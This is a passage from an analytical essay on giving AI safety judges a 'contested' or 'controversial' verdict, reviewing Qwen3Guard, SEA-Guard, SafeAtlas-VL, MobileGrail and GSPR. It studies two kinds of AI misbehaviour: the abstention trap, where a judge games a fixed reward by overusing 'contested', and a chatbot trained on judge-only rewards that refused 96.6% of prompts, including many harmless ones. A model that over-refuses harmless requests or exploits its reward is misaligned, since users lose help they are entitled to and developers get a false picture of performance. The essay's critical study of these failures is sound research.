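To fix this, Gao and colleagues reward abstaining only when no rollout in the group is right. If at least one is right, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. They also start by training on part of the data with plain right-or-wrong rewards, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 42.7% of the same questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed rewards.

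This remedy would work badly for contested safety items. Suppose two of eight rollouts answer "contested" and the other six pick one of the other two verdicts at random. At least one of the six would match the label 98% of the time, so the rule would almost always penalise "contested" on the items it is meant for. The rule would reward "contested" mainly where all the judge's other verdicts contradict the label, as they might on a mislabeled refusal.

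A developer can also have software outside the model decide when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with software that withholds an answer when a separate confidence estimate is too low. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same share of questions. Averaged over three models and three datasets, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the best separate confidence estimate. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain, and its remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

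They therefore trained models for accuracy alone and added the cut-off afterwards. At the same answer rate, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did at least as well in 10 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but a small classifier fitted to the trained model's internal activations largely made up for this.

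The equivalent for a safety judge would be to train it as usual, then have software replace its low-confidence verdicts with "contested". The operator could then adjust the confidence cutoff to mark more or fewer cases as contested, without retraining the judge. The confidence estimate would need its own training on the annotators' labels, because a judge trained on verdicts tends to become certain even when annotators disagree.

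### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, for example, has a "controversial" verdict for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which application's rules apply. The Qwen Team had few examples of such content, so it used models to create the labels.

The team divided its training data into two halves. On each half it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned towards "safe" and the other towards "unsafe". Both models then labeled the half they had not seen. The team kept the label if they agreed and labeled the item "controversial" if they disagreed. After the label distillation described earlier, the team trained the final judge by supervised fine-tuning, so Qwen3Guard offers no evidence about how a third verdict behaves under an outcome reward.

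The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on which mix of safe and unsafe training examples makes a model strict. In preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, changing some borderline verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe". But in the description of the method, the "strict" model, which tends to answer "unsafe", is trained with extra safe examples, and the "loose" model with extra unsafe ones. The preliminary result is what one would expect from a classifier, so the description probably has the two mixtures reversed. The contradiction doesn't affect the labels, because the method only needs two models that lean in opposite directions.

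The proportions do determine how many items become controversial. Suppose that a share *p* of the items that look alike to a model carry the label "unsafe". If the developer includes every safe item *k* times, the model should answer "unsafe" only when *p* is above $k/(k+1)$. If the developer repeats the unsafe items instead, the threshold falls to $1/(k+1)$. The two models then disagree when

$$\frac{1}{k+1} < p < \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

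With *k* = 2, this range runs from one third to two thirds. An abstention reward of two thirds would make abstaining the better choice in the same range. The Qwen Team calibrated its proportions on validation data.

Frequent labeling mistakes can also make clear cases "controversial". If annotators mislabel 60% of polite refusals as "unsafe", then *p* is 0.6 for those refusals, and the two models would disagree about them.

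The Qwen Team tested how the new label affected its four-billion-parameter judge, again counting "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The table gives F1 scores for some of the tests, but the averages cover all seven prompt tests and all seven response tests.

| Test | Two-class judge | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode for each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
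| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 90.9 |
| Average, prompts | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| Average, responses | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

The large gains on prompts depend on choosing the better mode for each test. An operator who used only one mode would do slightly worse than with the two-class judge. On responses, the strict mode alone does about one point better than the two-class judge.

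Choosing a mode after seeing the test scores unfairly favors the three-class judge, because it gets two attempts at each test while the two-class judge gets one. A fairer comparison would also give the two-class judge a strict and a loose threshold. Operators can reasonably choose a mode if they know how strict their own policy is, but they should choose it using separate validation data.

The results show that the datasets follow different policies. Aegis is strict about prompts, while ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are more permissive. The Qwen Team suggests that some dataset builders block risky prompts before they reach the chatbot, while others let borderline prompts through and rely on the chatbot to respond safely. The team also found that the datasets are less consistent with each other on prompts than on responses, which would explain why the choice of mode matters much less for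 responses.

### Other labels for borderline cases

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) also uses three classes: "safe", "sensitive" and "harmful". Its judges cover eight languages of Southeast Asia, where a remark that is harmless in one country can be offensive in another. For example, people bathe Buddha images at the beginning of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

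Tasawong and colleagues have a language model reason about each item ten times and pick one of five severity levels each time, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They average the ten scores and label the item "safe" if the average is below 0.33, "harmful" if it is above 0.66, and "sensitive" if it is in between.

Averaging can give the same label to two different kinds of item. If six passes label an item "harmful" and four label it "safe", the average is 0.6, so the item becomes "sensitive". If all ten passes label an item "sensitive", the average is 0.5 and the final label is the same. The model's verdicts conflict on the first item but consistently rate the second as mildly risky. An operator might want a person to review the first, but a fixed warning might be enough for the second.

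*SafeAtlas-VL* combines three guard models' verdicts to sort items into five levels, and calls the middle level "boundary uncertain". To check the order of the levels, human annotators compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one or a tie. When the items were one level apart, the annotators' choice followed the intended order 61.8% of the time and reversed it 15.8% of the time. When they were at least two levels apart, the figures were 80.2% and 5.8%. This supports using the levels as a scale of risk. But it doesn't show that the middle level contains the items people dispute, because annotators could all agree that an item is of medium risk.

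*SafeAtlas-VL* has two GPT models label each image and discards the image if the labels conflict, so the final judge learns about disputed requests and responses but not disputed images.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) changes the reward for ambiguous items without adding a verdict. Its judge checks each action an AI agent is about to take on a phone. An action is "unsafe" only if it completes a violation, such as sending money to the wrong person. But a judge can't always tell whether tapping "Send" will transfer the money at once or open a confirmation screen.

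If a confirmation screen follows, the correct label for tapping "Send" is "safe". A "safe" verdict earns the usual +1, but an "unsafe" verdict earns 0 instead of −1. Zhang, Li and Chen stress that this tolerance applies to uncertainty about when the harm occurs. Disputes about whether the user has permitted the action are closer to contested safety items, and the tolerance doesn't cover them.

The tolerance may also have little effect. In the paper's example, the judge earns nothing extra at this step for blocking or allowing the action, so the total reward is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". If training standardises rewards, as GRPO usually does, the size of the gap cancels out, so the update would discourage an "unsafe" verdict as strongly as it would without the tolerance. Reinforcement learning did reduce premature blocking, from 11.0% to 5.2% of violations for the larger judge, but this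 is the effect of the whole reward, and the ambiguous steps weren't tested separately.

A developer could remove the pressure only by giving both verdicts the same reward. A safety developer could do the same for contested items. Training on those items would then no longer push the judge towards either verdict, but it wouldn't teach the judge to recognise them as contested.

### A policy supplied with each item

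In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a judge to apply whatever policy appears in its prompt. They collected 19 sets of safety categories with 167 policies in total, including the personnel rules of 11 technology companies and rules for education. Each training prompt contains a sample of the policies from the item's dataset. The judge reasons about them, gives a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict and names the policy the item violates.

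Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 1,383 examples of reasoning by Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was given the correct labels. GRPO follows, with separate rewards for the verdict and the policy category. Li and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

They compared three versions. The first followed RSafe, with the same policies in every prompt. The second kept RSafe's rewards but varied the policies. The third, the full version, added the initial fine-tuning and the reward for naming the category. The table gives each version's average accuracy on the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict.

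| Starting model and tests | Fixed policies | Varied policies, same rewards | Full GSPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, familiar datasets | 84.2% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new datasets | 91.6% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar datasets | 84.0% | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, new datasets | 91.8% | 93.0% | 93.1% |

Varying the policies raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, and Qwen3-8B already scored 92.7% on the new datasets without any training. The judge improved much more at naming the violated policy. On familiar datasets, the Qwen2.5-7B judge's accuracy at this task rose from 30% to 67% when the policies varied, and to 78% in the full version.

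For contested items, it matters most whether the judge changes its verdict when the policy changes. These tests don't measure that, because each item keeps the label from its original dataset. Training may even teach the judge to ignore the policy when choosing a verdict. Li and colleagues always include the policy that an unsafe item violates, so no unsafe item appears in training under rules that would permit it. In one test made up of harmful prompts, the Qwen2.5-7B version gave the right verdict 97.2% of the time but named the right policy only 58.3% of the time. It evidently recognised many of the prompts as harmful without identifying the rule they broke.

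A better training set would contain the same item under different policies, with different labels where the policies conflict. The answer about the drug mule's pay could appear once with a rule that allows published figures and once with a rule that forbids them. In Jing and colleagues' authorisation benchmark, each operation similarly appears in both lawful and forbidden contexts.

A judge that reads the operator's policy could use a "contested" verdict for cases the policy doesn't cover. For example, annotators who rated the chatbot's question about Mount Everest disagreed partly because no rule covered whether changing the subject was acceptable. The operator could then add a rule, and the judge would apply it to later cases without retraining.

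### Objections to a contested verdict

A judge might answer "contested" on any item it has trouble classifying. The abstention trap shows that this can happen when the answer earns a fixed reward. The judge has less reason to overuse the answer when "contested" is one of the training labels, because it then earns nothing on items with a different label. But many of the "contested" labels may be wrong. In the earlier example with five annotators per item, more than half of the three-to-two splits came from slips on clear items. A developer who labeled every such split "contested" would mostly teach the judge to call clear cases contested.

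Adjudication reduces this problem, since it left only two of Jing and colleagues' 200 contexts unresolved. Developers can also test the finished judge on items that experts consider clear, which it should rarely label "contested".

Error rates alone can't show whether a judge overuses the contested verdict, because a judge can lower its error rate by answering only the easiest items. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. A fair comparison of two judges would therefore have both answer the same share of items.

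A more basic objection is that disagreement between classifiers is not the same as disagreement between people. Qwen3Guard, SEA-Guard and SafeAtlas-VL all rely on models to find borderline items. Models can give different labels because one of them fails to decode an encoded message, and they can give the same label to an item that people would disagree about. Tasawong and colleagues had 32 native speakers check samples of their data and found that 91.8% had correct labels. This check tested whether the labels were acceptable, but it didn't measure whether people would disagree about an item.

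The argument for using model conflict is mainly practical, since no developer can collect twenty human votes on each of a million items. But a developer could test the method on a sample. If twenty people labelled 300 "controversial" items and 300 others, their votes should be much more evenly split on the first group. If they weren't, the label would mostly reflect the models' weaknesses.

Even if a "contested" verdict is reliable, someone still has to decide what to do with the response. An operator who can only block or allow it has to treat "contested" as one or the other. Suppose that letting an unsafe response through is four times as bad for the operator as blocking a safe one. Blocking is then the better choice whenever *q* is above 0.2, so the operator should block every item between 0.3 and 0.7, and the extra verdict doesn't change the decision.

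The verdict is more useful if the operator has a third option, such as sending the item to a reviewer or asking the user to explain the request. But if a service handles a million exchanges a day and 2% are contested, spending one minute reviewing each contested exchange would take about 333 hours of work a day.

MobileGrail gives one output for whether an action is unsafe and another for whether to block it. A safety judge could similarly label an item as contested, and a separate rule that the operator can change could determine the response.

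The choice also matters when a judge supplies rewards for training another model. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on harmful prompts. One version of the reward depended only on the judge's verdict and counted "controversial" as not safe. A hybrid version also used a separate model's score for helpfulness. The table shows the reward rules, the chatbot's refusal rate, and the share of its responses that two other judges rated safe. In each pair of percentages, the first is without written reasoning and the second is with it.

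| | Reward from the judge alone | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 1 | helpfulness score |
| "Controversial" | 0 | helpfulness score |
| "Unsafe" | 0 | −10 or lower |
| Refusals | no separate rule | −5 or lower |
| Refusal rate after training | 96.6%, 95.2% | 5.3%, 6.2% |
| Safe according to WildGuard | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 97.4% |
| Safe according to Qwen3-235B | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 83.4% |

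Before training, the chatbot refused 12.9% of requests without written reasoning and 6.5% with it. Some of the later refusals were appropriate, because 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. But refusing every harmful prompt and no harmless one would give a refusal rate of only 90.5%. If the reported rates cover the whole test set, a rate of 96.6% means that the chatbot refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

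The comparison doesn't show whether the strict treatment of "controversial" caused these refusals, because the hybrid reward makes three changes at once. It stops penalising "controversial" responses, adds a score for helpfulness and penalises refusals. Any of the three could have lowered the refusal rate. The refusal penalty and the helpfulness score seem the likelier causes, because when the judge is the only source of reward, a plain refusal gets the full reward whether or not "controversial" counts as safe.

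To test whether the treatment of contested responses was the main cause of the rise in refusals, the Qwen Team could repeat the training with the judge's verdict as the only reward, but change the reward for "controversial" from 0 to 1. If the refusal rate still rose to about 95%, the main cause would be something else. The reverse test would keep the hybrid reward but penalise "controversial" responses as heavily as unsafe ones. Qwen3-235B rated fewer of the hybrid version's responses safe, and this test would also show whether some of the responses not rated safe were contested ones that the reward had not penalised.
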